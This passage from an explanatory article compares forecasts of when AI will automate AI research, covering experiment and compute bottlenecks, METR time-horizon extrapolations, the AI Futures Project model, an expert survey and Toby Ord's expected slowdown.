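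The same data can support an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether AI research needs more chips to make use of more thinking. Even the version that divides by three assumes σ = 1, which is generous if experiments are a bottleneck.

### Measuring the slow steps directly

A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article questioned whether estimates like these address the right problem. The commenter suggested looking at what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as poor data efficiency or the lack of continual learning, and measuring how fast each obstacle is shrinking.

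There is some evidence of this kind for one candidate blocker, judging what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This weakens the case that judgement is a lasting blocker. But choosing the next step in an ongoing project is easier than choosing a research programme for the next two years, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

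Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies record how researchers divide their time, which would be a simple way to look for blockers. If coding fell from half of a researcher's week to a tenth, and waiting for experiments rose from a tenth to half, the company would know that experiments now limit how fast research goes. It would also help to know whether the company then bought more chips for experiments and whether the waits got shorter. Chan and colleagues also recommend randomized trials that compare people working with and without AI. METR found it hard to recruit volunteers for such trials, so laboratories might have to run them with their own staff.

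### How forecasts treat slow steps

Forecasts for the next few years rely heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They write that some "tentative extrapolations" of the faster trend suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects that last months.

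The result does not depend on the fastest trend continuing. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Starting from there, and counting 160 working hours as a month, the horizon in June 2028 would be:

| Horizon doubles every | Length of task in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 years |
| 4 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 5 weeks |

The extrapolation does not model slow steps separately. The trend already reflects obstacles that held back AI before 2026, but it would not include a new one. It also reflects the very fast budget growth of those years, but not any later change in that growth. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear goals, so this extrapolation, like Tadepalli's, could miss a blocker that is a different kind of task. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the forecast extends well beyond that.

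The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, does include some slow steps in its December 2025 model, where progress depends on coding, computing power for experiments and skill at choosing experiments. The delay argument clearly changed the group's forecast. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier one, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

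The group's forecasters have since given median dates for that milestone ranging from 2028 to the early 2030s. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The model takes the growth of chips and staff as given, so discovering a new blocker would not increase spending in it.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and they gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen would make the experts' median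 even later.

The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Members can account for blockers and money however they like, but the median forecast doesn't show how much weight they gave to either. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and computing power, Toby Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than a date for AGI. This fits his argument that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning are nearly used up. His forecast therefore depends partly on money running short, and a cheaper training method is the most direct way it could prove wrong.

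Other forecasts are about acceleration itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study that asked about effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without the growth rate tripling if such a system still had to wait for chips and experiments.

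| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Slow steps | Extra money for a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | Only those already in the trend | Only as past budget growth |
| AI Futures Project | AI fully automates coding | 2028 to early 2030s | Experiments and choice of experiments | No, budgets are fixed in advance |
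| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each expert | Left to each expert |
| Ord | AI progress slows | From 2027 | Cost of reinforcement learning | Yes, but not enough of it |

The first and third rows forecast different milestones, so the gap of more than twenty years between them doesn't measure how much people disagree about blockers. Both forecasts could be right, because AI could automate months-long research projects in 2028 and still fall short of the best lawyers, managers or teachers for many years. To compare the forecasts properly, someone would have to ask both groups about the same milestone, once assuming that computing power for experiments keeps tripling each year and once assuming that it stops growing.
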